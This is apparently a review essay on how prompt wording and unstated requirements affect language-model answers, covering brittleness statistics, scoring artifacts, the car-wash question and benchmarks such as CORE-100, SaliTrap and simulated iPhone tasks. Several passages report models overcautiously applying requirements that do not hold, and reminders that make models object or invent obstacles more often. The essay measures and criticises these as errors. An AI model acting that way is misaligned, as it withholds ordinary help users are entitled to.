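Suppose a model answers four versions of each of four questions. It gets one question right every time, one wrong every time, one right in three versions and one right in only one. Half of the 16 answers are right, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The variance within each question is zero for the two it answers consistently and 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875 for the other two, so the average over all four is 0.09375. Dividing this average by the total variance gives a brittleness of 0.09375 ÷ 0.25 = 0.375.

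Brittleness was about a half for most of the downloadable models and above a quarter for the commercial ones. These figures are not the share of answers that wording decides. A model that gets every question right in 95 versions out of 100 has a brittleness of 1, because its questions don't differ in difficulty, even though it is nearly always right. Chance also inflates brittleness, because Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once. A program that ignored the prompt and tossed a coin would also score close to 1. They therefore describe the variation within questions as an upper limit on the effect of wording.

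### When the scoring causes the difference

Rewording a prompt can also change how a model phrases its answer without changing what the answer means. Suppose a test asks why a captain returns to an island, and the stored answer is "to find his brother". Word-level F1, a common scoring rule, counts the words that the reply and the stored answer have in common. It takes the share of the reply's words that occur in the stored answer and the share of the stored answer's words that occur in the reply, then divides twice their product by their sum.

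In response to one version of the prompt, the model writes "to find his brother" and scores 1. In response to another, it writes "He goes back to look for his sibling". Two of these eight words match two of the four words in the stored answer, so the score is 2 × 0.25 × 0.5 ÷ 0.75, or 0.33. Both replies are correct, but the change in the prompt's wording lowers the score by two-thirds, to less than the 0.75 that the wrong reply "to find his boat" would have scored.

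Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the wording sensitivity in earlier work comes from how answers were scored. On multiple-choice tests, a common shortcut is to compare the probabilities the model gives to the listed options and take the highest, without letting the model write anything. If a prompt makes the model likely to begin with "The correct answer is", those probabilities can be a poor guide to the option it would have named in a written answer.

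Hua and colleagues put the questions from six tests into 12 differently worded templates and gave them to seven models. They scored the replies with each test's conventional method, where one existed, and also had a second model judge whether each reply meant the same as the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the conventional accuracy of Google's small model Gemma-2 ranged from 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options, to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the second model judged the written replies, accuracy averaged 90% with a standard deviation of half a point.

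Human readers who marked a sample of the replies largely agreed with the judging model. On a mathematics test, where the conventional scorer already recognised equivalent ways of writing an expression, it gave similar results to the judging model. A scorer that accepts every correct form of an answer is therefore enough to remove the false sensitivity, even without a judging model.

The criticism only partly applies to *Brittlebench*. Romanou and colleagues had the models write out an answer, and they altered the questions as well as the text around them. But they asked for a single letter, so a small model that wrote a comment first could lose marks. That may partly explain why the smallest Llama scored lower when quotation marks and blank lines were added.

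Hua and colleagues' data also contain more sensitivity to wording than their conclusion suggests. The human readers marked replies to 300 questions, 50 from each test, under all 12 templates. On 27% of the questions, at least one template changed whether the answer was right. For Gemma-2, the share was 14% on ARC-Challenge and 48% on GPQA Diamond, which has much harder science questions. Overall accuracy can still stay almost level because gains and losses cancel out. That is acceptable to a researcher comparing models, but it doesn't help a user who needs a right answer to one particular question.

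The analyst also judges replies differently from any of these scorers. She would accept "sibling" for "brother", but she would object if a new wording of her request turned a full page into five bullet points. A scorer that checks only meaning would mark both versions as correct. For requests like hers, Hua and colleagues' method removes some false alarms but also misses some real differences.

### Whether people react to wording as well

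Survey researchers have long known that a question's wording and the order of its answer options affect people's replies. Whether varying the wording of instructions affects people and models similarly is a newer question. In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) recruited Americans online to rate how offensive a text was or to name the emotion in it. They wrote ten versions of each instruction. Ten people judged each text under each version, and nobody saw more than one version of the same task. Five downloadable models received the same instructions and gave 100 replies per text and version.

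These tasks often have no single right answer, so Li and colleagues compared distributions of replies. Their measure, Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when two versions draw the same mix of answers and grows as the mixes overlap less.

People and models both shifted noticeably when the labels changed, for example to synonyms or to a scale with more steps. This is hardly a fault, because a finer scale changes the question slightly. Typos and a reversed order of labels affected the models more than people. However, two groups of ten people will differ somewhat even under identical instructions, so the study could easily miss a small effect on people. The models were modest by current standards, and the largest, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, was the steadiest.

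*Brittlebench* included no people, but together the two studies suggest that people do have an advantage over models when words are misspelled. A colleague reads "sumarise teh report" as easily as the correct version, while even Claude Opus 4.5 scored several points lower when instructions contained such mistakes.

People and models look more alike on contested material. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) took 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies and wrote rules for labelling them, such as how to recognise negative campaigning. The three, all doctoral students, labelled the texts independently. Thirteen models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, labelled them using the same rules.

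They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. In the seven studies where the students agreed more with each other, their alpha averaged 0.61. Excluding the oldest model, which did worse, agreement between the models and the students ranged from 0.47 to 0.64. In the other seven studies, alpha was 0.28 among the students and between 0.29 and 0.44 for the same models. The students had no joint training and didn't discuss hard cases, so a practised team would set a higher standard. Still, given a written rule and no chance to ask about it, recent models applied it about as consistently as educated people did, unlike most models that Webson and colleagues tested in 2023.

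For most of the models, small changes to the prompt altered more labels on texts the students had disagreed about than on texts they had agreed about. Some sensitivity to wording therefore reflects ambiguity in the text or the rule, which might also lead two competent people to give different answers.

A change of wording should affect a model's answer most when the model is close to undecided. If only two answers are possible, the probability of the first is 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* is its lead in the raw scores from which the model computes probabilities. If the two answers are level and a change of wording raises *z* by 1, the first answer's probability rises from 50% to 73%. If the first answer is already 4 ahead, the same change raises its probability from 98.2% to 99.3%, which nobody would notice.

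In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) give an example near the tipping point. They had a language model read descriptions of two business models and say, from an investor's viewpoint, which was more likely to succeed. They phrased the question in several ways meant to be equivalent and ran each phrasing 20 times. Rearranging the clauses changed the result by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with the other phrasings. Turning verbs into nouns changed it by 16.5 points from the original, while using synonyms changed it by only 3 points, which could have been chance.

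These are large effects, but they come from one pair of texts, and no people took part. The question also has no answer anyone could look up, so two investors might well have disagreed, or changed their minds if asked again in different words. Changing the question's meaning had a much larger effect. The result moved by 69 points when Camuffo and colleagues replaced the investor's viewpoint with an environmental activist's.

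They also sent one unchanged prompt to GPT-4o 100 times. The probability it gave to the first business model ranged from 0.68 to 0.92. Because answers vary this much even when the wording stays the same, detecting an effect of wording requires averaging over many runs.

### How often another wording rescues a failed answer

A user who gets a bad reply cares about the chance that the same request in other words would have worked, which can be calculated from the model's brittleness, *B*, and its overall accuracy, *p*. Let *q* be the share of versions in which the model gets a particular question right. If the user picks two versions at random, the first fails and the second succeeds with probability (1 − *q*)*q*. Averaged over all questions, this is the variance within questions, which equals *B* × *p*(1 − *p*). The first version fails with probability 1 − *p*, and dividing by this gives the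 chance that the second succeeds when the first has failed, which is *B* × *p*.

The chance is 21% for a model with an accuracy of 85% and a brittleness of 0.25, which is about the lowest that Romanou and colleagues report for the commercial models. It is 35% for a model with an accuracy of 70% and a brittleness of 0.5, as a downloadable model might have. Both figures overstate the effect of rewording, because they include answers that would have changed if the same wording had been rerun, and answers that failed only because of typos in the first version.

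Hua and colleagues' human marking avoids most of that. Their templates contained no deliberate damage, and the models always took the most probable token, so chance had little effect on the answers. They report a Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement, of 0.81 across the 12 templates, and 1 minus kappa can be used in place of *B* in the formula. The chance that another template corrects a failed answer is then 0.19 × *p*, which is less than one in five at any accuracy. The models were Gemma-2 and GPT-4.1-mini, both older than GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, yet the estimate is close to the 21% for commercial models.

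A third or fourth wording will probably add less than the second, because the questions the model still gets wrong after several attempts are mostly those it gets wrong however anyone words them. Trying many more wordings, as automatic prompt-search programs do, will still yield a few more correct answers, but only if there is a way to recognise them.

So roughly four in five failures on clear questions with a definite answer would probably have happened even if the question had been worded differently. The share may be lower for open requests such as the analyst's, where wording can affect length and layout as well as correctness, but none of these experiments measured that. They also left out questions that depend on an unstated requirement, such as whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, where changes to the prompt can alter the answer.

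When users try again, they often add information as well as reword, and the added information can matter much more than the phrasing. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the rule for one of their worst tasks, which concerned an adversary's domestic politics, to specify what counted, what did not and how to treat mixed cases. The students in the study had needed this clarification as much as the better models had. Agreement among the three students rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and agreement between the students and several recent models reached between 0.54 and 0.64. Two small models from 2024 got worse with the longer rule.

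## Tests of requirements that nobody states

Rewording a request does little good when the model has overlooked something the user never thought to mention. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, traces the best-known example to a user of the social network Mastodon called Kévin. In February 2026 he asked ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Mistral whether he should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, where he wanted to wash his car. All four told him to walk.

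If he had followed that advice, he would have arrived at the car wash without a car. His question doesn't mention that the car has to come along, but this follows from what he wants to do, so it is an unstated requirement rather than missing information. The question spread quickly online, and several groups have since built tests around it.

### One question, 53 models and 10,000 people

Wunderlich (2026), in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, tested the question for Opper, a company that gives software developers access to many models through one service. Each model had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give a reason. When asked once, 42 of the 53 models chose "walk". Wunderlich then asked each model ten more times. Five models (Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4 and three of Google's Gemini models) chose "drive" every time, and 33 never did.

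Wunderlich writes that the results got worse in the second round, but the share of right answers hardly changed, from 11 of 53 (21%) to 106 of 530 (20%). The results seemed worse because the standard had risen from one right answer to ten out of ten. Of the 42 models that failed on the first run, 32 also failed on all ten reruns, which matters more to a user deciding whether to run a prompt again. A model with a one-in-ten chance of success would fail all ten reruns about a third of the time, so some of the 32 might eventually have succeeded, though most users would have given up long before then.

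The wrong answers mostly argued that 50 metres is a short walk and that walking saves fuel. Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer mentioned that the car would have to go through an automatic wash, but still recommended walking. Some of the right answers had equally poor reasoning. Two of Perplexity's models recommended driving because walking burns calories and producing food to replace them causes pollution. In all ten reruns, one of the two, Sonar, gave the same argument but concluded that the user should walk.

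The polling company Rapidata showed the question to 10,000 people, who had two buttons to choose from, and 71.5% chose to drive. Wunderlich had expected far more, and his article opens with the claim that any human knows the answer instinctively. (He also writes that people beat 48 of the 53 models, but by his own counts seven models got at least eight out of ten, which leaves 46.)

Wunderlich describes no check that the people polled had read the question properly. If everyone who read it chose to drive and everyone else answered at random, 57% of the 10,000 would have had to answer at random to produce 28.5% wrong answers, since random answers are right half the time. That seems too many, so probably some people read the question and were misled by the short distance, as the models were.

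The test has other limits. It uses a single wording of one question, and that question became famous because models got it wrong, so the test can't show how often models miss unstated requirements in general. Ten runs are also too few to tell a model that is right 70% of the time from one that is right 90%. And the article recommends adding context to prompts, which Opper sells tools for.

### Moving the car wash further away

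Sonar's first answer shows why counting right answers isn't enough. A model may choose to drive because it takes into account that the car must be there, or because it favours driving for some other reason. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate these two explanations by changing the distance.

They took seven downloadable models and read off the probability each gave to "walk" and to "drive" as its next word after the question. Their score is the difference between the logarithms of the two:

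*s* = ln *p*(walk) − ln *p*(drive)

When *s* = 0, the model gives "walk" and "drive" equal probability. Each point multiplies the odds of "walk" by about 2.7, so a score of 2.2 means "walk" is nine times as probable as "drive". Li and colleagues computed the score for a trip to a car wash at 14 distances between 10 metres and 100 kilometres. They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where it makes sense to walk if the shop is close and to drive if it isn't.

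If the requirement settles the matter, the score for the car wash should be below zero at every distance. Ten metres or ten kilometres, the car has to go. The score for coffee can rise and fall as it likes without affecting this. But the model may instead treat the need for the car as one more reason to drive, to be weighed against the short distance. In that case the car-wash curve should look like the coffee curve moved down by a fixed amount *δ*:

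*s*(car wash, *d*) ≈ *s*(coffee, *d*) − *δ*

A model of this kind will still recommend walking whenever the distance is short enough for its liking of walking to exceed *δ*.

All seven models behaved more like the second description. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, for example, scored 8.4 for coffee 10 metres away, and its car-wash curve was 2.9 lower on average. That predicts a score of 5.5 for a car wash 10 metres away, and the measured score was 4.9. As the distance grew, its scores first favoured driving at 5 kilometres for coffee and at 2 kilometres for the car wash, so they still favoured walking to a car wash a kilometre away.

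Six of the seven models favoured walking in all six phrasings of the question at 100 metres. The exception, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, gave the right answer, driving, in all six because it had only a weak bias towards walking to begin with. Its score for walking was just 0.9 even for coffee at 10 metres, so a downward shift of about 2.5 for the car wash was enough to make it favour driving at every distance. In Wunderlich's test, where it also had to give a reason, the same model chose driving in only one of ten runs.

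Li and colleagues support their case with the correlation between the two curves, which was at least 0.80 for every model on the car wash and on two similar questions about petrol and a flat tyre. Correlation is a weak test because it ignores steepness. A car-wash curve a tenth as steep as the coffee curve could correlate with it perfectly. The gap between the curves wasn't always constant either. For the smallest model, it was 13.9 at 10 metres but averaged 10.1. The better evidence is that six of the car-wash curves switch from walking to driving as the distance grows, which could not happen if the need for the car decided the answer.

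The models also got these scores without being able to write anything before choosing, so a commercial assistant that reasons first may do better.

### Taking the requirement away

Li and colleagues wrote 500 prompts, called HOB, and gave them to 14 models to find out whether the problem extends beyond cars. The prompts cover five kinds of unstated requirement. In some, something must be present at the destination, as a car must be at a car wash. In others, the chosen method must be able to do the job, which rules out carrying a sofa home on foot, or a precondition must be met, such as having sound tyres before a drive. In the rest, the place must offer the service or must be open.

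Where such a requirement applied, the models chose correctly 84% of the time on average. Their accuracy was 62% on the car-wash kind and 82% to 93% on the other four. The famous question therefore comes from the hardest of the five groups, and a user who judged models by it would greatly overestimate how often they fail on the others. Li and colleagues also wrote 19 scenarios in three versions, and accuracy rose from 70% to 84% as the tempting detail (a short distance, low price or quick method) became less attractive.

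HOB has the same weakness as the original question, because a model that always picks the more cautious option will score well on it. Li and colleagues therefore built a second test, CORE-100, with 100 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair differ by at most a few words, and the difference removes the requirement. In one pair, "couch" becomes "lamp". Nobody can carry a couch home, however near the shop is, but a lamp is easy to carry.

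They ran each prompt seven times on ten models in July 2026. Let *p*A be the share of runs in which a model chooses the cautious option when the requirement applies, and *p*R the share in which it chooses that option when the requirement is gone. Selectivity is the difference:

*S* = *p*A − *p*R

A model that always responds correctly to the change has a selectivity of 1. A model that always chooses to drive scores 1 − 1 = 0, and one that tosses a coin scores 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. GPT-5.4 chose the cautious option in 92% of runs when it should have and in 31% when it shouldn't have, so its selectivity is 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61. The people who rated the same prompts scored 0.965 − 0.098 = 0.867.

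| | *p*A | *p*R | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.993 | 0.117 | 0.876 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.993 | 0.167 | 0.826 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.184 | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.916 | 0.306 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.804 | 0.394 | 0.410 |
| Human raters | 0.965 | 0.098 | 0.867 |

All ten models more often applied a requirement that didn't hold than missed one that did. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed one, so it would have scored full marks on an ordinary test. But in 19 of the 100 pairs, it usually chose the cautious option in both cases, as if the lamp were as heavy as the couch. GPT-5.4 did the same in 29 pairs and missed the requirement in 8 others. The analyst would see this kind of error in a summary that rightly omits the sick leave on page 14 but also needlessly omits a colleague's move to another team.

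By then, some models no longer made the original mistake, but others still did. On the 16 pairs of the car-wash type, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the requirement every time, DeepSeek V4 Pro 96% of the time, and GPT-5.4 47% of the time. Li and colleagues warn that the viral question may have entered training data and raised some of these figures.

### How good the people were

The human score of 0.867 is inflated because Li and colleagues used the same ratings to choose which pairs went into the test. Five people judged each version of a scenario. The researchers kept a pair only if at least four of the five chose the expected option in both versions, and if it passed several checks on confidence and wording. In every pair they kept, *p*A for the raters was therefore at least 0.8 and *p*R at most 0.2, so the raters' selectivity could not have been below 0.6. GPT-5.4 scored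 0.61, just above that minimum.

The models had no such help, since Li and colleagues fixed each batch of pairs before running any model on it. A fair comparison would need new people to answer the finished test. Even against the raters' inflated score, DeepSeek V4 Pro is slightly ahead, and the margins of error for three other models, among them Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, include that score.

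The raters chose the cautious option in 96.5% of cases where it was right, while only 71.5% of Rapidata's 10,000 people chose to drive. Differences between the groups and between the questions help explain this gap. The 22 raters had training and written instructions, earned $35 an hour and could answer "both" or "depends", while the people in the poll could only press one of two buttons. CORE-100 also contains only scenarios on which people agreed. The car wash seems to have been dropped, since the candidate scenario with its number in the list failed the human checks even after Li and colleagues had rewritten it once.

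The poll also had no question about how the 10,000 respondents would get to the car wash to buy a gift card, so it gives only half of a selectivity score. Some of those who chose to drive may drive everywhere, just as GPT-OSS-120B tends to choose driving.

### Whether the models know what they fail to use

A model trained on a large share of the world's writing has probably learned that washing a car requires the car, even if it recommends walking. Jo tested this more directly in one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. He changed the distance to the car wash to 100 metres and ran each version of the prompt 20 times.

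With no additional text, the model never chose to drive. When Jo told it that it was an expert adviser and that the user was at home, owned a Honda Civic and had parked it in the driveway, it chose to drive 6 times. When he kept the expert role but replaced those facts with an instruction to work through the situation, task, action and result in that order, it chose to drive 17 times. It described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 of those answers, but wrote about getting the person there in the three failures.

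Advice on how to proceed thus helped more than facts, even though it did not mention cars. This fits the wider form of the frame problem. Jo also replied to wrong answers by asking how the car would get washed if the user walked. When the original prompt had no additional text, the model corrected itself in 19 out of 20 cases. Jo concedes that the question almost gives the answer away, but the model could clearly identify the unstated requirement when something directed it there.

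Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) make the same claim on a larger scale in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*. Their test, SaliTrap, has 1,145 requests that depend on something impossible but include figures that could prompt a model to calculate. One user wants to carry 300 kilograms of sand to a building site in a funnel that must stay open at the bottom, and asks how many trips this will take. Another plans to pay for 280 yuan of groceries with tokens from an amusement park. A model passes if it points out the problem and doesn't then give the plan or calculation anyway. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 54.8% of the time. GPT-5.5 passed 45.5% of the time, and eight models passed less than 30% of the time.

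These percentages are low partly because Wu and colleagues selected the requests to make models fail. While building the test, they tried each request on one of four models and kept it only if that model missed the hidden problem. If the model noticed the problem, another model rewrote the request to hide it better. All four were also among the 12 models they later tested, and they included the two that scored highest. Wu and colleagues say that SaliTrap exposes weaknesses and doesn't estimate how common they are in everyday use. They report no human score, and a busy clerk who received the question about sand might simply divide 300 by the weight of a load.

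Wu and colleagues' evidence that the models have the relevant knowledge comes from replies that mentioned the problem and then carried out the request anyway. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Zhipu, did this on 44% of the requests. They report that it went ahead 86% of the time after mentioning the problem, but that figure excludes every reply in which it mentioned the problem and stopped. If we include those replies and exclude ones that mentioned the problem only late, the figure is 62%. The same calculation gives 20% for Claude Opus 4.7.

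They then returned to such replies from four models and asked each model only whether the impossible thing was possible. Each got more than 90% right. This result is less informative than it appears, because the models' first replies had already shown that they knew it was impossible. The experiment left out the requests to which a model had raised no objection, where its knowledge was in doubt.

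SaliTrap counts a reply as a failure if it points out a problem and then carries on with the task, but doing so isn't always a mistake. A helpful colleague might say that the supermarket won't accept the tokens and then work out what the groceries cost after the discount.

### Whether a general reminder is enough

A standing instruction to check for hidden requirements can help a model that has the relevant knowledge but doesn't use it. Wu and colleagues report that light prompting of this kind substantially closes the gap. Their most effective prompt told the model to check first whether the tools, materials and conditions were adequate for the task. It raised GLM-5.1's score from 25.9% to 57.4% and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 13.4% to 42.5%. These gains are large, but they removed only 42% of GLM-5.1's failures and 34% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's.

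The gains may also be partly illusory. Every request in SaliTrap is impossible, so a model that objected to everything would score 100%. An instruction to look for obstacles could raise the score just by making the model object more often, and we can't rule this out without also testing it on requests that can be fulfilled.

In CORE-100, Li and colleagues made such a comparison for three similar instructions on four models: to think step by step, to list the conditions that must hold for the goal, and to break the goal into steps. Only one of the 12 combinations improved selectivity by more than chance could explain. DeepSeek R1 gained 0.04 when told to break the goal into steps. When GPT-5.4 was told to list conditions, its accuracy didn't change where a requirement applied, but it applied more requirements that weren't there, so its selectivity fell by 0.04.

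A fourth instruction, which told the model to imagine that the most prominent thing or place in the question was unavailable, made performance worse. DeepSeek R1 noticed real requirements as often as before, but it invented so many others that its selectivity fell from 0.84 to 0.53. This problem would not have shown up in a test without pairs.

These results count against the claim that a reminder nearly closes the gap, but they may be too pessimistic. CORE-100 requires the answer on the first line of the reply. If a model obeyed that rule, any list of conditions in its visible reply came after the answer and couldn't affect it. Only a model with hidden reasoning could list the conditions before answering. GPT-5.4 had missed the requirement in 8 pairs, and the list corrected almost none of them. A list written after the answer would explain this, but Li and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

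In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) reports accidentally finding signs of a similar effect. He gave his earlier four-step instructions to a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a ten-line prompt, the model answered correctly in all 100 runs. He then put the same steps in the prompt for InterviewMate, his product for coaching people through job interviews. That prompt had grown to more than 60 lines, and the model was right in 0 of 20 runs with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

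Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to answer before it reasons. In a separate trial, one reply began "Short answer: Walk", went through the four steps, and ended by telling the user to drive, so the user read the wrong answer first.

That can't be the whole explanation. In the version that scored 0 out of 20, no reply mentioned that the car had to be there, even after giving its answer. In the other version, only 2 of the 6 right answers mentioned it. The long prompt also told the model to play a candidate in a job interview, which is an odd role for answering a question about a car wash. Jo didn't remove the suspect lines to see whether the score recovered. He also didn't test Claude Sonnet 4.6 without his instructions, so the 100 right answers may be due as much to the newer model as to the prompt.

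Even so, a fall from 100% to 30% or less is too large to be chance. A trick that works in a plain chat window may not work in an app that has its own long prompt.

Naming the particular requirement works much more reliably than giving a general reminder. In a third version of each CORE-100 scenario, Li and colleagues added a clause saying, for example, that the couch is far too heavy to carry. Every model then chose correctly at least 95% of the time, and Llama 4 Scout rose from 80% to 97%. An equally long clause about the colour of the couch made no difference. But the user has to know which requirement to mention, and often she finds out only when the first reply ignores it.

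### Requirements hidden in a phone's settings

Agents are models that carry out tasks in software as well as writing replies. An agent may need to check its environment to find a requirement that the request doesn't state. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested this with 205 tasks on a simulated iPhone. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, simulated the phone by reporting what each action did.

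In one task, the user wants to connect a colleague's AirPods so that the two of them can listen to a podcast with one earphone each. Connecting the AirPods takes two steps, but the agent should also notice that the phone sends different sound to each ear and that the volume balance is set far to the right. If it leaves both settings alone, the two listeners will hear different things, one of them faintly. Correcting the first setting pauses the podcast, so the agent has to start it again. To pass, it must do all of this.

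The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, passed 48.3% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 39.5% and Gemini 3 Pro 38.5%. Missing one condition fails the whole task, so these figures understate the agents' abilities. GPT-5.2-pro met 73% of the individual conditions on average. When agents met only some of a task's conditions, it was often because they had acted without checking the relevant settings first.

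As with SaliTrap, the selection of tasks affects the score. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept a task only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed it completely. Requiring a complete pass is a strength, since it shows that an agent could find every hidden requirement. But the rule also removes the tasks that every model handled well, so the 48.3% figure is a poor guide to how often an agent will let down its owner.

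The main results contain no human score. Two experts besides each task's author had to agree that users would share its requirements, but their agreement doesn't show that people would meet them. For example, many iPhone owners have never heard of the setting that sends the same sound to both ears.

The results are also from an earlier generation of models. OpenAI has since released GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and Anthropic has released Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. The newer models won't necessarily do better on these tasks. GPT-5 passed 44.9%, but its immediate successor, GPT-5.1, passed only 20.5%. Scores on the other tests are also a poor guide to how a model will do on these. DeepSeek R1 came second on CORE-100, close to the human raters, but passed only 24% of SaliTrap and 22% of the iPhone tasks. Choosing sensibly between two given options is evidently much easier than thinking of what to check.

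The agents could not ask the user anything. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter defend this by saying that many assistants work in the background, where interruptions are unwelcome. A person sharing her earphones wouldn't need to know about the settings beforehand, because she would put one in, hand over the other and ask whether the other person could hear.

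## Studies of people's prompts and of incomplete requests

Researchers who write test questions know what they have left out, but people who write their own prompts often don't, because they leave out what they take for granted or haven't thought about yet. Programming is a good field for studying the effect of these omissions, since anyone can run the finished program and see whether it does what the person wanted.

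### What beginners leave out

*Substance Beats Style* (Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,749 prompts by 80 students at American institutions who had taken one programming course. Each student saw a function's name, its inputs and a few examples of what it should return, then described in English what it should do. An OpenAI model, code-davinci-002, wrote the program from this description without seeing the examples. The student then saw which examples the program got wrong and could edit the description or give up.

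In one task, the function had to calculate a grocery bill from quantities, prices and a tax rate. One student told the model to multiply each quantity by its price, add up the results and multiply the total by one plus the tax rate. The arithmetic was right, but it gave 15.4401 on the first example, and the correct answer was 15.44. The student added a sentence about shortening the result to two decimal places, and the next program passed.

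Lucchetti and colleagues tested whether vocabulary causes such failures, as students and teachers often assume because beginners don't talk about programs as experts do. They marked every reference to a dozen common programming concepts in 953 of the prompts. They then replaced one term at a time with another that students use, such as "whole number" with "integer" or the reverse, and had three newer models write 200 programs for each version. Replacing an odd term with a standard one never reliably improved the programs. The opposite change sometimes made them worse, especially when the new word meant something else to a programmer. For instance, a "set" is a different kind of data from a list, and a function that prints a result doesn't return it.

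The facts in the prompt mattered far more. Experienced teachers listed what a description of each task needed to include and checked 290 sequences of attempts against these lists. The program worked 90% of the time when a student's last prompt contained every item, and 29% of the time when at least one was missing.

That comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The teachers based their lists partly on what successful prompts contained, so complete prompts were bound to look successful. Students also stopped at the first program that passed, even if it passed by luck. Lucchetti and colleagues made a second comparison, in which luck matters less, by having other models write new programs from the same final prompts. GPT-4o succeeded with 86% of the complete prompts and 46% of the incomplete ones, while the smallest Llama 3.1 model succeeded with 50% and 14%. The stronger model supplied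 more of the missing information, but it still failed on over half of the incomplete prompts.

Some of these gaps are hard to classify. A shop assistant would round a bill to the nearest cent without being told, so rounding looks like an unstated requirement. But a programmer might well leave the result unrounded in case another program needs the exact figure, and for her, whether to round would be missing information.

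Students who failed often couldn't tell what the model lacked. Many went in circles, editing the description only to get a program that gave the same wrong results as an earlier one. Of the sequences of attempts that included such a circle, 30% ended in success, compared with 72% of the others. Most edits inside a circle only reworked what the description already said. Students broke out of a circle in 44 sequences, in 33 of them after adding a new fact or more detail and in only 7 after a trivial change of wording.

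The difficulty was known before this study. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* cites *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (Zamfirescu-Pereira et al., 2023) for the point that novices are less skilled at giving complete, detailed instructions from the start. The student data suggest that teaching them technical vocabulary would do little to fix this.

### Records of people at work

Unlike the students, people doing their own research often have no examples of the right result, and may not know what they want until they have read an answer that disappoints them. For *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of queries from three junior researchers in electrical engineering, computer science and construction science. All three used DR Tulu, a research agent, which is a model that searches the web and the scientific literature and writes a long report with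 citations. DR Tulu can't hold a conversation, so a dissatisfied user had to submit a whole new query.

This gave Wen and colleagues 203 pairs, each with a first query and the final query that replaced it. In 176 pairs, or 87%, the final query contained information that the first one lacked. Of those 176 first queries, 45% lacked the scope of the question, such as a period or a population, 37% lacked a precise technical term, and 33% lacked a preference, such as which things to compare. Some lacked more than one of these.

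Terminology seems to matter more here than it did for the students, but the two results are compatible, because "whole number" and "integer" give a model the same information, while "a fungus" gives much less than *Duddingtonia flagrans*. Wen and colleagues replaced the species name with "a fungus" in a question about how temperature affects the nets this fungus uses to trap prey. DR Tulu then wrote partly about other fungi, and its score fell from 0.75 to 0.25.

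Three people are a small sample. The pairs include only questions whose first answer failed, so they don't show how often first queries fail. Nobody reran the first queries unchanged, so some of the later successes may have been due to chance.

Larger collections of chats exist, and *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* cites an analysis by Herlihy and colleagues (2024) that found incomplete instructions are common in them. But logs are a poor way to measure how often people have to try again. They don't record what the person wanted, and someone who was satisfied can look the same in them as someone who gave up. An analyst who deletes the paragraph about sick leave by hand leaves the same record as one whose summary was perfect. Counting follow-up messages could also overstate the number of retries, because people often think of changes after reading a good first draft. Wen and colleagues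 avoided part of this problem by telling their three participants to check each answer and keep revising until they were satisfied, which ordinary users have no reason to do.

### A request that arrives in parts

Chat users usually supply a missing fact in their next message instead of rewriting the whole prompt, as people do when they talk to each other. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* measures how well this works with models. Researchers from Microsoft and Salesforce split complete instructions from existing tests into pieces that each contained one element. One problem asks how much profit Josh made on a house that he bought for $80,000 and repaired for $50,000, which raised its value by 150%. In the split version, the user first asks how much profit a friend made by selling his home, then gives the price, the repair cost and the rise in value in separate messages.

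Another model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated the user. It had the whole instruction and revealed at most one piece per turn, choosing the piece that best fitted the conversation, so a clarifying question got a relevant answer. The model under test could offer a solution at any turn and was scored on its best one. The conversation ended when a solution was right or the pieces ran out. The six types of task included writing code, querying a database, solving school mathematics problems and summarising documents, and each type had about 100 instructions. The researchers ran every instruction ten times on each of 15 models.

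Cutting up an instruction might lower scores just by damaging the instruction. To check for this, the models also received all the pieces at once, as a list in a single message. The table gives average scores (0 to 100) over the six tasks, calculated from the published results for each task.

| Model | Original instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.1 | 77.8 | 47.3 |
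| GPT-4.1 | 76.2 | 74.1 | 49.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71.3 | 70.5 | 43.8 |
| o3 | 70.1 | 68.6 | 43.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.3 | 39.5 | 24.5 |

Models scored nearly as well on the list as on the original instructions, so dividing the instructions had not lost information. Spreading the pieces over several turns lowered the average model's score by 39%. The paper also describes the drop as one from 90% to 65%, but its detailed results average about 67 for the original instructions and 40 for those spread over several turns.

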